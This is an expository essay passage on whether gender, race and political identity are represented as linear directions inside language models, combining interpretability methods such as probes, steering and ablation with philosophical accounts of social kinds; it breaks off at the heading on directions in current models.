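# Can gender, race and political identity be located as directions inside language models?

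## What would it mean to find a social category inside a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next. Interpretability is the study of how such a network gets from the text it is given to its prediction. Fairly abstract properties of a text, such as whether it is in French or is about a woman, often seem to correspond to directions in the lists of numbers that the network computes along the way. Researchers have reported such directions for gender, race and political ideology, and have used them to predict group labels, remove information about a group, and change what a model writes.

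Gender, race and political identity exist outside language models, and philosophers have long argued about what they are. So the claim that a model "has a gender direction" could mean several different things, some easy to establish and some very hard. Telling them apart requires a few technical concepts.

### Activations and directions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are networks made of a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. Such a list is a vector, and it can be pictured as a point. Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, three fix a point in a room, and longer lists fix points in spaces with more dimensions. Small models use hundreds of numbers per token and large ones can use tens of thousands,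 according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

The residual stream is the running sum of vectors that a model keeps for each token. It starts as a vector that the model looks up in a table. Each layer then computes something from the current vector and adds the result back in, so the activation at any layer is the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far.

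Each layer makes two kinds of addition. Attention heads, which work in parallel, bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a separate block works on one token at a time. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, illustrate this with the phrase "Michael Jordan plays". One head carries information about "Michael" to the token "Jordan". The token-by-token blocks combine the two names into a representation of the athlete and add what the model has stored about him. Another head carries that information to the last token, where "basketball" becomes the likely next word. Heads matter for social categories because the cue that signals a group (a name, a dialect or an explicit statement) may appear many words before the point where a researcher takes a measurement. Each head's output is a vector that researchers can examine separately.

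No single number in the list is likely to go up whenever the text is about a woman. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe how single units often respond to several unrelated things. In the residual stream, the individual numbers also have no special status because, as Elhage and colleagues observe, one could rotate the whole space and adjust the layers to match, and the model would behave exactly as before. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are lines that may run through the space at any angle. Projection finds where an activation lies along a direction by dropping a perpendicular from the point to the line. In arithmetic, this means multiplying each number in the activation by the corresponding number in the direction, adding up the products, and dividing by the direction's length if the units matter. The result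 is a single score.

### Six sentences in two dimensions

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, a pronoun coordinate and an occupation coordinate. The pronoun coordinate is 3 when the sentence contains "he" and 1 when it contains "she". The occupation coordinate is 3 for an engineer and 1 for a nurse. A researcher collects six sentences in which, as in much real text, the engineers are mostly men.

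| Sentences | Activation (pronoun, occupation) | Score along (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Two with "he", engineer | (3, 3) | 12 |
| One with "he", nurse | (3, 1) | 10 |
| One with "she", engineer | (1, 3) | 6 |
| Two with "she", nurse | (1, 1) | 4 |

The simplest way to look for a gender direction is to subtract the average of the "she" sentences, (1, 5/3), from the average of the "he" sentences, (3, 7/3). This gives a mean-difference direction of (2, 2/3), which lies on the same line as the (3, 1) in the table. The pronoun coordinate alone separates the two groups perfectly. The direction also has an occupation component of 2/3 only because this sample happens to contain more male engineers than female ones.

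Another method is the linear probe, a classifier or regression that predicts a label from a weighted sum of the activation's numbers. If the researcher codes "he" as +1 and "she" as −1 and fits the weights by least squares, the probe puts a weight of 1 on the pronoun coordinate and 0 on occupation, because the pronoun coordinate minus 2 gives the label exactly. So two standard methods give different "gender directions" for the same six sentences. Real data are messier, and a probe will also put weight on occupation whenever that improves its predictions.

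Researchers can steer a model by adding a direction to its activations while it generates text, to shift what it writes. Adding the mean-difference vector (2, 2/3) to a "she" sentence about a nurse, (1, 1), gives (3, 5/3), which moves the pronoun coordinate all the way to "he" and the occupation coordinate a third of the way towards engineer. Someone who then saw more engineers in the output might conclude that the model links men with engineering, even though the added vector itself included a shift towards engineer. Researchers can also ablate a direction, setting the part of an activation that lies along it to zero, to see what the model does without it. Because the mean-difference direction is tilted towards occupation, ablating it turns the male engineer's (3, 3) into (−0.6, 1.8), which shrinks the occupation coordinate as well as the pronoun coordinate. Ablating the pronoun axis instead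 would give (0, 3) and leave occupation unchanged.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that the probe's weights and the steering vector are different kinds of object rather than two estimates of one thing. Suppose we halve the units of the occupation coordinate, so that all its values double. The mean difference (2, 2/3) becomes (2, 4/3), but a probe with weights (3, 1) has to become (3, 1/2) to give the same scores as before. The two arrays no longer point the same way, although the model's behaviour hasn't changed. Steering and ablation also differ, because the length of the vector matters when we add it but not when we remove everything along its line. These differences don't invalidate any of the techniques, but a paper that reports finding, measuring and pushing "the" gender direction may be describing more than one thing.

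### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that a concept might be a direction is older than today's models. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, studied the word vectors inside an earlier type of neural language model. They found that pairs of words with the same relationship often differed by roughly the same vector. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result very close to the vector for "queen". This method correctly answered almost 40% of their grammatical analogy questions. Later work has criticized the analogy test more than the underlying idea. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, judged the standard test flawed but still found such regularities in several popular sets of word vectors. Lee, Canby and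 colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that one well-known set scored 75% on one collection of analogies and below 30% on a larger one.

The survey's title names the general idea that neural networks represent concepts as directions. The strong reading, that this holds for every concept a network uses, is false. Models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for instance, which no single line can capture. The weak reading is that it holds for some concepts. Lee and colleagues object, with some justice, that this can't be refuted, because any counterexample can be dismissed as not one of the "some". They want each claim to name one feature, in one model, at one location, on one set of data. A study of the board game Othello shows how much the choice of feature matters. Researchers trained a small language model on records of moves and then looked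 for the state of the board in its activations. Linear probes were only 62 to 75% accurate when the stones were labelled black and white, but 99% accurate on the same model when the same stones were labelled "mine" and "yours".

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives the standard formal treatment of contrasts like male and female. It distinguishes three senses in which people used "linear": the differences between paired words all lie along one line, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change the concept without changing others. The paper defines a concept as anything one can vary in isolation, and identifies each concept by counterfactual pairs, which are words that differ only in that concept, such as king and queen or man and woman.

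The link between pairs and probes is short enough to give here. At its last layer the model has a vector c for the context so far and a vector w for every word in its vocabulary. It gives each word a probability proportional to exp(c · w), where the dot is the same multiply-and-add as in projection. Divide the probability of "queen" by that of "king", take the logarithm, and what remains is

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = c · (w(queen) − w(king)).

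If the differences for all such pairs point along a common direction, then the context's score along that direction gives the log-odds of the female word over the male one, up to a positive factor that varies with the pair. This is what a linear probe computes. Park and colleagues add that if French texts were mostly about men, a trained probe for gender could pick up on whether a text is French, whereas the word-pair direction would not. This is the engineer problem again, and well-chosen pairs are one remedy.

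The researchers tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta. For every concept except the relation of a thing to its part, the word-pair differences lined up far better than differences between random words. They also tried to steer the model by adding a concept's direction to its internal representations. Adding the word-pair direction could disturb other concepts, so they first corrected it for correlations across the whole vocabulary. Given the words "Long live the", the unaltered model's top choice was "king". When they added enough of the corrected direction, "queen" became the top choice and "king" dropped out of the top five. The odds of "King" with a capital against "king" without one did not change, as the theory requires.

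This is impressive, but it depends on the pairs. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) objects that a single pair can correspond to several concepts, so the pairs may fail to isolate the intended one. The method also needs a concept with two poles, and it is not obvious what the opposite of a race would be. In a later paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) treat male and female as a natural contrast and note that many concepts, such as being about an animal, have none.

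### Why training might favour directions

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation of why a language model's word pairs line up even though nobody instructs it to line them up. In the paper's mathematical model, every next word corresponds to a full set of yes-or-no concepts, and a context settles some of these and leaves others open. For example, the context "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but leaves gender open, so the next word may be "king" or "queen".

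Suppose the trained model has learned the correct odds of a female word against a male one in contexts that leave gender open, and those odds are the same whatever else the sentence is about. By the formula above, the difference between "queen" and "king" then has the same product with every such context as the difference between "woman" and "man". In those contexts, the two differences therefore act as the same vector. Equal odds is a strong assumption for gender, because in ordinary text the odds of "she" depend a good deal on whether the sentence is about nurses or engineers. Jiang and colleagues extend the argument to concepts that depend on one another, but in that case it gives a space of a few dimensions, which need not be a line.

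Jiang and colleagues' other argument avoids that assumption. In a context that settles gender, such as "She is the", the probability of "king" ought to be close to zero. Under the formula, this happens only if the product of the context vector with the queen–king difference becomes very large. Training therefore has to find a vector that separates female contexts from male ones. In such problems, gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the model's numbers step by step during training, tends towards the direction that separates the two groups by the widest margin. There is only one such direction, and every word pair faces the same contexts, so all the differences align with it. Jiang and colleagues prove this for a simplified version of the training objective in which the context vectors stay fixed, and their simulations also produce linear structure.

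Both this account and the formal theory of Park and colleagues apply only to the last layer, just before the model outputs a word. Lee and colleagues note that experiments tend to find the clearest directions in the middle layers. The reason is still an open problem, so the theory supports most reported directions less than its frequent citation suggests.

### Social kinds and their stand-ins

A social kind is a category whose existence or nature depends on social practices, norms or attitudes. Money is the usual example, because a banknote is money only if people treat it as money. Many philosophers think that gender and race are social kinds, though others reject the idea and those who accept it disagree about which practices matter. An experiment on a language model can't study a social kind directly, so it needs an operationalisation, a measurable stand-in for the concept, such as pronouns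 for gender or voting records for ideology. Stand-ins for the same concept can differ a lot. Lee and colleagues observe that Park's group studied gender using nouns like "king" and "queen", while a study from the AI company Anthropic examined gender bias in sentences that begin with someone asking a nurse a question. Although both are work on "gender", a direction found in one may not be the same as a direction found in the other.

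### Four claims

With all this in hand, the statement that a model has a gender direction comes apart into four claims:

1. One can predict a gender label from the model's activations.
2. The representation that makes this possible is one-dimensional.
3. The model uses that representation when it produces its output.
4. The representation stands for gender, the social category.

Probes show that a property can be predicted from a model's internal representations. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) sets out the usual inference that if a probe does well, the model has learned something relevant to the property. The probe's score depends on the choice of probe and test data as well as on the model, so even this modest claim applies only to a particular set-up.

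A probe can predict a category even if the model represents it in more than one dimension. A probe for a two-way label always returns one set of weights, and hence one direction, whatever the shape of the underlying representation. Knowing that a representation is linear doesn't show that it is one-dimensional either, since a flat plane is also linear. Yao and colleagues make this point with the circle of days and months, which lies in a two-dimensional plane; no single direction in that plane is enough to represent it.

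A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Suppose the later layers in the six-sentence example ignore the pronoun coordinate and choose the next word from the occupation coordinate. The probe would still predict the pronoun perfectly, even though the pronoun coordinate would have no effect on the model's output. Researchers therefore steer and ablate, changing the activation to see whether the output changes as it should. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses the philosopher Harding's criteria for representation, which make the same distinction: a pattern of activations must carry information about a property, and the system must use that information for its task. Harding also requires that the pattern be capable of misrepresenting its object. The paper drops this last condition, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything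 by itself.

The possibility of error helps clarify the claim that a coordinate represents a social category. English speakers sometimes call a ship "she", and the pronoun coordinate would then give the ship the same value as a woman. That value is a mistake if the coordinate represents gender, but not if it represents the pronoun. The activations are identical on either reading. The model may well use them to write "her" later in the sentence, but that wouldn't show which reading is right, because the choice of "her" is a matter of grammar. Whether the coordinate represents gender depends partly on how well pronouns measure gender, which social scientists would call a question of construct validity, and partly on what gender is. More experiments on the model can help with the first three claims, but they cannot settle this one alone.

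A direction gives each sentence a graded score, so sorting sentences into categories also requires a cut-off. In the table, any cut-off between 6 and 10 sorts the six sentences correctly, and the natural choice is 8, halfway between the two groups' average scores. If we add two sentences that use "they" for a single person, with a pronoun coordinate of 2 in both, the one about an engineer, (2, 3), scores 9 and is classed with the men, while the one about a nurse, (2, 1), scores 7 and is classed with the women. A researcher could instead create a third class for scores between 6 and 10, which would contain both new sentences and sort the original six just as well. Because the scores are the same under either scheme, the researcher needs some other basis for choosing the number of classes.

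## What do philosophers think gender, race and political identity are?

A theory of what gender is might supply that basis. Philosophers have offered many theories of gender and race, and some of them conflict less than they seem to, because people who ask "What is race?" may want to know different things. Haslanger (2020), in *Tracing the Sociopolitical Reality of Race*, starts with an easier case. If you point to a small wiggly thing in the corner and ask what it is, you probably want to know its species, and an entomologist can tell you it's a silverfish, but it is much less clear whom to ask about race.

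In *Gender and Race* (2000), Haslanger separates three projects. In a conceptual project, philosophers spell out what people have in mind when they use a word. In a descriptive project, they look for what the word actually refers to, if anything. In an ameliorative project, as Haslanger later called it, they work out which concept would best serve our legitimate purposes. A theory can succeed at one of these and fail at another. In *The Metaphysics of Gender*, a recent survey, Díaz-León goes further and argues that nobody can say what gender really is independently of aims and values.

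### Gender

The simplest account, which Alex Byrne has recently defended, is the biological one, on which a woman is an adult human female and a man is an adult human male. Even Talia Mae Bettcher, a philosopher who thinks "woman" has other meanings as well, has written that this definition seems right on its face. Howard and Laskowski (2026) reject it in *Gender Unrealism* because some people who aren't intersex report that they are neither men nor women. If we believe them, there are more genders than sexes, so genders can't be sexes. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a defender of the biological account can reply that "agender" describes how somebody relates to being a man or a woman, not a third category alongside them. Howard and Laskowski make a better point when they say that societies also treat people in patterned ways according to their presumed sex, which explains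 a good deal whatever the word "woman" means.

Haslanger's account, which is ameliorative, starts from the pattern. It makes someone a woman if and only if:

1. people regularly and for the most part observe or imagine her to have bodily features that they take as evidence of a female's role in reproduction;
2. in the dominant ideology of her society, these features mark her as someone who ought to occupy certain social positions, which are in fact subordinate; and
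3. her meeting conditions 1 and 2 plays a role in her systematic subordination along some dimension, such as the economic or the legal.

Haslanger's definition of a man replaces "female" with "male" and "subordinate" with "privileged" in the definition of a woman. Subordination is therefore part of what it is to be a woman, not an effect of being one. Haslanger also defines gender within particular contexts, because a person's social position can shift. For example, being Black and male makes someone a target for police violence in some contexts in the United States. A man in that situation isn't socially positioned as a man in Haslanger's sense, but he isn't positioned as a woman either.

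The standard objection to Haslanger's definition, which makes subordination part of being a woman, is Mari Mikkola's point that the Queen of England was a woman and wasn't subordinate. One reply is that she was subordinate in some way. Haslanger is willing to accept that some females may not be women in the defined sense, and she hopes that feminism will one day leave females but no women in that sense. This would be absurd as an account of what "woman" ordinarily means, which Haslanger isn't trying to give. The objection matters more for anyone who wants to apply the definition to a language model, since the model learned the word from people who call the Queen a woman.

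*The Metaphysics of Sex and Gender*, by Sveinsdóttir (who now publishes as Ásta), drops the requirement of hierarchy and treats gender as a conferred property, one that people have because of how others regard them. Sveinsdóttir compares this to baseball, where the umpire tries to judge a pitch's physical trajectory, but the pitch is a ball or a strike because of the umpire's judgement. An explanation of a conferred property has to specify the property, who confers it, by what act or attitude, when, and what they are trying to track. People in a given context confer gender by perceiving someone as having some further property, and they may be wrong about it. Depending on the context, that property may be a role in reproduction, a way of presenting the body, or a part in preparing the food at a family gathering. One person can therefore count as a woman in one context and not in another, and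 Sveinsdóttir concludes that there is no single context-independent property of being a woman.

Sveinsdóttir thinks sex is conferred too, but by legal authorities who record it, usually once, on the advice of doctors and parents. The biologist Anne Fausto-Sterling estimates that about 1.7% of people don't fall neatly into either sex. Chromosomes, genitals and hormone levels also divide people in different ways. These facts are a problem for the biological account but don't refute it, because, as Sveinsdóttir concedes, its defenders can treat each of these traits as an imperfect sign of someone's sex.

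If other people's perceptions determine a person's gender, it may not match the gender that person identifies with. Jenkins (2016), in *Amelioration and inclusion*, objects that Haslanger's definition marginalises trans women, and proposes two concepts, gender as class and gender as identity. Jenkins defines the second through the metaphor of an internal map. Someone has a female gender identity if her map has formed to guide a person classed as a woman through the social and material realities characteristic of that class. For example, she may feel awkward or afraid if she enters a place that her map marks as off limits. Jenkins (2018), in *Toward an account of gender identity*, compares this account with two rivals, one that defines gender identity as a set of dispositions and one that defines it as self-identification.

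Bettcher and Matthew Andler point out that a trans woman who hasn't come out may also feel bound by the norms for men, so she seems to have two maps. Howard and Laskowski add that a map of the Sahara is the right one for you because you are in the Sahara, not the other way round. But Jenkins uses the map to define gender identity, so the Sahara objection works only against someone who thinks the map also settles which gender a person is. Kirk-Giannini holds that a person's gender depends on gender identity if the person has one, and otherwise on social position. Hernandez and Bell (2025), in *Much Ado About Nothing*, challenge the motivation for including gender identity in the theory at all.

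Howard and Laskowski's own view distinguishes what a category is from what makes someone a member of it. They imagine a secret society that outsiders recognize by its uniforms and volunteer work. Its members are the people who know a secret handshake, so a member too ill to volunteer still belongs and an outsider in a stolen uniform doesn't. Similarly, they think social norms constitute the category of woman, but a person belongs to it to the degree that she desires, for its own sake, to conform to those norms. They combine this with expressivism, which explains a statement's meaning by the attitude it expresses. On their view, calling someone a woman expresses a plan to classify her by those norms, for instance by using "she", and other things being equal this is correct when she has that desire. They don't list the norms, which they leave largely to social scientists, so researchers can't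 yet use the theory to decide what to look for in a text.

Two further accounts are closer to how scientists think about kinds. Natalie Stoljar holds that women form a type because of real natural and social resemblances among them, though they need not all share any one feature. Bach (2016), in *Social Categories are Natural Kinds, not Objective Types*, replies that it takes very little to be a type. An "objective type" is any set of things that really share a property, and Haslanger's examples include the things exactly one mile from her dog's nose. The sentences that scored above 8 in the earlier table also form an objective type. Researchers who find a cut-off along a direction that picks out a set of texts have therefore made only a minor discovery, since any such set is an objective type.

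Members of a natural kind, by contrast, share many properties for the same underlying reason, so biologists can study a few members of a species and draw conclusions about the rest. In historical kinds, that reason is copying. Bach's examples include *Homo sapiens*, the Chevy Nova and "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star". In *The Importance of Realism about Gender Kinds*, Bach argues that women and men are historical kinds that cultures reproduce, and that research has to discover what defines them, just as it does for species of mosquito. This directly challenges Haslanger and Díaz-León, because on Bach's view our political aims are relevant to what we should do about gender but not to what it is.

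### Race

Philosophers disagree about whether races exist. Kwame Anthony Appiah argued that they don't, because nothing could play every role that people want race to play. Eliminativists like Appiah accept that people classify each other by race and that this does harm, but they deny that the classification corresponds to actual races.

Philip Kitcher and Robin Andreasen have tried to keep a biological basis for race without the old racial essences. On this view, a race is roughly a population whose members have mostly had children with one another over many generations. Social barriers can keep such populations apart, so Haslanger (2013) lists this as a view on which race is both biological and social.

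Haslanger's own definition of race parallels the one for gender. A group is racialised in a context when it meets three conditions. First, people there observe or imagine its members to have bodily features that they take as evidence of ancestry in a certain region. Second, under the local ideology, those features mark members as suited to positions that are in fact subordinate or privileged. Third, meeting the first two conditions plays a role in their subordination or privilege. Whether a group is a race can therefore vary by time and place. Italians, Germans and the Irish were once racialised in the United States and now are not, and Brazilians and Americans use different criteria for who counts as Black. Haslanger suggests keeping the word "ethnicity" for groups that are like races but without the hierarchy.

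Population naturalists and constructionists like Haslanger disagree about the race of someone whose appearance misleads people about her ancestry. If races are breeding populations, her race depends on her actual ancestors, but if they are racialised groups, it depends on what people presume about her ancestors. Charles Mills, another constructionist, listed seven possible criteria for a person's race: appearance, ancestry, one's own awareness of that ancestry, other people's awareness of it, culture, experience and self-identification. These usually point to the same race, so it is easy to overlook that they are distinct, and Mills was interested in the cases where they conflict.

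Joshua Glasgow, whom Haslanger counts among the eliminativists, has also defended a very thin form of realism with Jonathan Woodward. They argue that groups with disproportionately common visible features, such as a skin colour, are real in the way that the things around a tree are real. Bach treats these groups as another case of objective types. Appiah would presumably not deny that they exist, but would doubt that they can serve the purposes for which people have used race.

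### Political identity

The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that some concepts are essentially contested, meaning that people who use them properly will keep disagreeing about their proper use, and neither evidence nor analysis will end the disagreement. Gallie's examples included art and democracy. Such a concept applies to something people value, and different people rank its several parts differently. For democracy, Gallie mentioned citizens' power to remove a government, their equal access to office and their active participation in politics.

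This kind of dispute can be described in terms of directions. Suppose two countries score (3, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 3) on Gallie's three components. One person weights the components 2, 1 and 1, which gives the countries totals of 8 and 7. Another weights them 1, 1 and 2, which gives totals of 6 and 9. They agree on every fact about both countries but disagree about which is more democratic, because each has a definite but different direction in the same three-dimensional space. "Left-wing" and "conservative" plausibly work this way too, at least among people who are proud of the label and argue about who deserves it.

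Political identity also covers at least three things that surveys measure separately. Party attachment is a sense of belonging to a party, which people can keep even when they disagree with much of what the party does. Self-description is the label people choose when asked to place themselves between left and right, or liberal and conservative. Policy positions are views on issues such as taxes or abortion. *Ideology in America* (Ellis and Stimson, 2012) describes a sizeable group of Americans who call themselves conservative but want the government to spend more.

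The three also differ in what makes them true of a person. Policy positions depend only on what someone thinks about the policies. Party registration, which researchers sometimes use as a stand-in for attachment, is a conferred status in Sveinsdóttir's sense, since an official record makes someone a registered Democrat. Self-description raises a question that Howard and Laskowski ask about gender, which is whether identifying as something is enough to make you that thing. They follow Bettcher in thinking that it isn't, because people may identify as something for tactical reasons. A voter might similarly join the rival party to vote against its strongest candidate.

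### Looping effects

Classifying people can change them. People learn what others expect of their category, and some adapt while others resist. Eventually the old description no longer fits, so the classifiers revise it. Ian Hacking called this a looping effect. Multiple personality was one of his main cases, because patients and clinicians learned partly from each other what the condition was supposed to look like. Sveinsdóttir describes something similar in her own life. She acts out the available conception of a woman every day, though she resists parts of it, and she writes that the more she acts it out, "the more accurately it fits me".

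Epstein (2025), in *Social Ontology*, distinguishes theories of how social construction happens from theories of what it produces. Looping is about how construction happens, and most of the accounts above can accommodate it. Bach, for example, allows historical kinds to change over time and remain the same kind, as species do. But looping creates a practical difficulty for anyone who measures the categories. A direction fitted to texts from the 1950s could accurately capture how people then wrote about women and still misclassify texts from today.

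### Does dispute rule out a sharp representation?

A language model could contain a discrete representation of gender, race or political identity even though philosophers dispute what these categories are. The dispute would rule this out only if representing something sharply required the thing itself to have a sharp and settled nature. That isn't required, since people have quite a definite idea of unicorns, which don't exist. Even if Appiah is right that there are no races, a model could learn exactly how people sort one another into them.

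In *What Are We Talking About?*, Haslanger (2005) gives an example of a category that can be both precise and disputed. At her son's school, a pupil was officially tardy if he arrived after the 8:25 bell. But on Wednesdays her son's teacher didn't hand in the attendance sheet until after the first period, so no one in that classroom was ever tardy on a Wednesday. A pupil who arrived at 8:40 on a Wednesday was tardy by the official rule and on time by the classroom's. Both rules are precise, since each sets a cut-off on the single axis of arrival time, but people could still disagree about which one defines tardiness, or whether the school should have the category at all.

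Haslanger calls the explicit, public concept the manifest concept, and the one people follow in practice the operative concept. A model trained on school handbooks would presumably learn the manifest concept of tardiness, and one trained on attendance sheets the operative one. Haslanger thinks the manifest concepts of race and gender still tend to be about nature, while in practice we may be tracking social positions. Mills made a similar point about the political concept of a person, which in theory covers everyone: "all persons are equal, but only white males are persons". Language models learn from text that contains both definitions of these categories and many examples of people applying them, so only experiments can show which concept a given direction matches.

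Folk theories can also be definite. *Engineering Social Concepts* (Neufeld, 2024) describes an experiment by the psychologist Frank Keil, in which children and adults heard about a horse that doctors had made to look and behave exactly like a zebra. They judged that it was still a horse. Psychologists usually conclude that people attribute a hidden essence to animals, and there is evidence that people think of genders and races in the same way. A language model could learn this way of thinking from what people write, whether or not such essences exist.

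None of this rules out a model representing the category itself, rather than only the usage or the folk theory. Haslanger relies on semantic externalism, the view that what we mean depends partly on our surroundings. In an example from the philosopher Tyler Burge, a patient believes that she has arthritis in her thigh. She is wrong, because her community applies the word only to ailments of the joints, and her word has that meaning even though she doesn't know it. Likewise, people may be talking about a social kind when they believe they are talking about a natural one. Bach's condition for reference is that a kind regulates our use of a term, through observation, testimony and so on, in a way that leads to successful predictions and explanations. If text alone can provide such a link, even a crude stereotype inside a model might represent gender, though badly. Whether text can do this is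 an open question, and disagreement about the nature of gender doesn't settle it.

### Stereotypes, statistics and causes

Psychology offers a reason to expect models to form sharp representations of social groups. Neufeld describes a tradition, going back to Eleanor Rosch, which holds that our concepts mirror the statistics of our environment. The statistics that matter most are how likely a feature is given the category, and how likely the category is given the feature. On this view, if the media keep pairing pit bulls with aggression, people will come to think of pit bulls as aggressive, and a campaign to present them as friendly will fail as long as the pairings continue. Some philosophers explain the biases of machine-learning systems in the same way, with the slogan "garbage in, garbage out".

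The six sentences about engineers and nurses fit this tradition. Two-thirds of the "he" sentences are about engineers, compared with one-third of the "she" sentences, a gap of 1/3. The occupation coordinate rises by 2 from nurse to engineer, so the mean-difference direction leans towards occupation by 1/3 × 2 = 2/3. This lean is a stereotype in the statistical sense.

Neufeld argues that this tradition leaves out the beliefs about causes that concepts also contain. These beliefs can change while the statistics stay the same. For example, two people who have seen the same dogs may disagree about why pit bulls are aggressive. One who thinks they are aggressive by nature will want to ban the breed, while one who blames irresponsible owners will want to regulate owners. Neufeld also cites work by Guillermo Del Pinal and colleagues, which suggests that people may expect both male and female professors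 to be clever and hard-working, but think of a woman's cleverness as the result of her hard work and a man's as independent of it. If they are told that a professor is lazy, they tend to doubt the professor's cleverness when she is a woman but not when he is a man.

A mean-difference direction can't capture this. It would lean just as far towards engineering whether women avoided the profession, firms refused to hire them, or the researcher had collected an unrepresentative sample. To test whether a model has learned the causal belief, one would have to repeat the psychologists' experiment by describing a lazy professor, changing only the gender, and checking whether the model's estimate of cleverness falls by the same amount.

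### What shape should one expect?

The philosophers who proposed these accounts were not writing about activations, so the expected shape of a representation has to be inferred from their definitions. This is easiest for the biological account. If gender is sex and nearly everyone falls clearly into one of two sexes, one axis with two clusters should be enough. Chromosomes, genitals and hormones would need separate axes only where a text treats them separately.

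Haslanger's definition needs at least two coordinates. The first could be +1 if people perceive a male body and −1 if they perceive a female one, and the second +1 for privilege and −1 for subordination. Men are then at (1, 1) and women at (−1, −1), and the direction (1, 1) separates them well, with scores of 2 and −2. But a man whom the police target for being a Black man is at (1, −1), and the Queen, if she really was free of subordination, is at (−1, 1). Both score 0, although they differ on both coordinates. Condition 3 isn't a coordinate, since it concerns why someone is subordinate. It is also hard to see how one could change a woman's gender, on this definition, without changing how she is treated. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann have used this difficulty to argue against some causal models of discrimination.

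A resemblance account suggests a cluster in several dimensions, though a single direction can still separate members from non-members. Suppose there are four relevant similarities and any three are enough for membership. Counting a person's similarities and setting the cut-off between 2 and 3 identifies the members, and a direction can represent this count because it is a weighted sum with equal weights. But there are four ways to score 3, and the direction doesn't distinguish between them. On Bach's view, the similarities should be strongly correlated because cultural copying passes them on together, so a single direction might predict a great deal. But on his view the history of copying makes someone a member, and a perfect imitation with a different history could produce the same activations.

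Haslanger mentions four groups that are currently racialised in the United States: Blacks, Whites, Asians and Native Americans. A model would need three dimensions to keep all four equally far apart, since a plane can hold only three points that are all the same distance from each other. Political identity might take several shapes. One would expect a cluster for each party, a single scale for self-description (the survey question already assumes one), and a separate dimension for each policy issue on which people's views vary independently.

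Sveinsdóttir's account is the hardest to capture with a single direction. Suppose people at a clinic track perceived anatomy, while people at a family lunch track who does the cooking. To match both groups when the two properties disagree, a weighted sum would have to give anatomy more weight than cooking at the clinic and less at the lunch. No fixed set of weights can do this, and adding a coordinate for the setting doesn't help, because it only moves every score in the same setting up or down by the same amount. On the expressivist view, calling someone a woman expresses the speaker's plan, so the representation should vary with the speaker as well as the person described.

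But a representation can be much simpler than the thing it represents. Money depends on banks, laws and expectations, yet a model might have one direction for it. A transformer also isn't limited to weighted sums. Its early layers could compute from the setting whether anatomy or cooking matters, and its later layers could store the answer on a single axis. Finding that axis therefore wouldn't refute Sveinsdóttir, and finding ten dimensions wouldn't refute Byrne. A better test is whether a direction fitted in one setting works in another. If the model has learned the sort of status that Sveinsdóttir describes, a direction fitted to anatomy in texts about clinics should fail on texts about family lunches, whereas a direction for biological sex should work on both. But a direction could also fail because the two sets of texts use different words to indicate gender.

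## Is there a gender direction?

Gender is the strongest case for a single direction. English marks it with a few very common words, mostly paired, so researchers can easily collect examples that differ in little else. They have found directions that predict gender labels well, both in early word vectors and in current models. But "gender" can mean several things in a text, and it isn't obvious that one direction represents them all.

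### Ten pairs of words

The best-known gender direction comes from word vectors, in which each word has the same vector in every sentence. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) used vectors of 300 numbers that the program word2vec had learned from Google News articles. They chose ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he", "daughter" and "son", and "Mary" and "John", and subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair.

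The ten differences were not parallel, as they would be if gender were exactly one direction. Bolukbasi's group gave three reasons: different pairs carry different associations, some words have other meanings (one can "man" a station or "grandfather" a regulation), and word counts in any finite sample are noisy. To find what the differences had in common, the group scaled them to the same length and computed their principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the variation each accounts for. The first component accounted for most of the variation. With ten random vectors in 300 dimensions, which are nearly perpendicular, each component would account for only about a tenth. The group took the first component to be the gender direction.

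They also checked the pairs against people's intuitions. Crowdworkers in the United States listed words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and words that are gendered by stereotype, such as "sewing" and "football". The researchers then classified each word by which member of a pair had the closer vector.

| Word pair | Accuracy on words gendered by definition | Accuracy on words gendered by stereotype |
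|---|---|---|
| daughter–son | 93% | 91% |
| she–he | 92% | 89% |
| woman–man | 90% | 83% |
| female–male | 84% | 75% |
| Mary–John | 75% | 87% |

Words that are female by definition and words that are only associated with women can both score as female on a gender direction, so the score alone doesn't distinguish them. Bolukbasi and colleagues found a second direction in the word vectors that separates words gendered by definition from the rest. It therefore takes both directions to tell that "queen" means a woman and "receptionist" doesn't.

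The zero point of the direction doesn't reliably separate male words from female words either. "Male" and "female" both scored on the female side, though "female" scored higher, so a researcher who classified words by the sign of their score would have labeled "male" as female. Bolukbasi and colleagues guess that phrases like "male nurse" may explain the score of "male".

Gender in these vectors may have more dimensions than the dominant component captures. All ten pairs contrast a female word with a male one, so their differences could not reveal a third category. The component also reflects only what the ten pairs share, and other researchers still recovered a good deal of gender information after removing it.

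### Directions in current models

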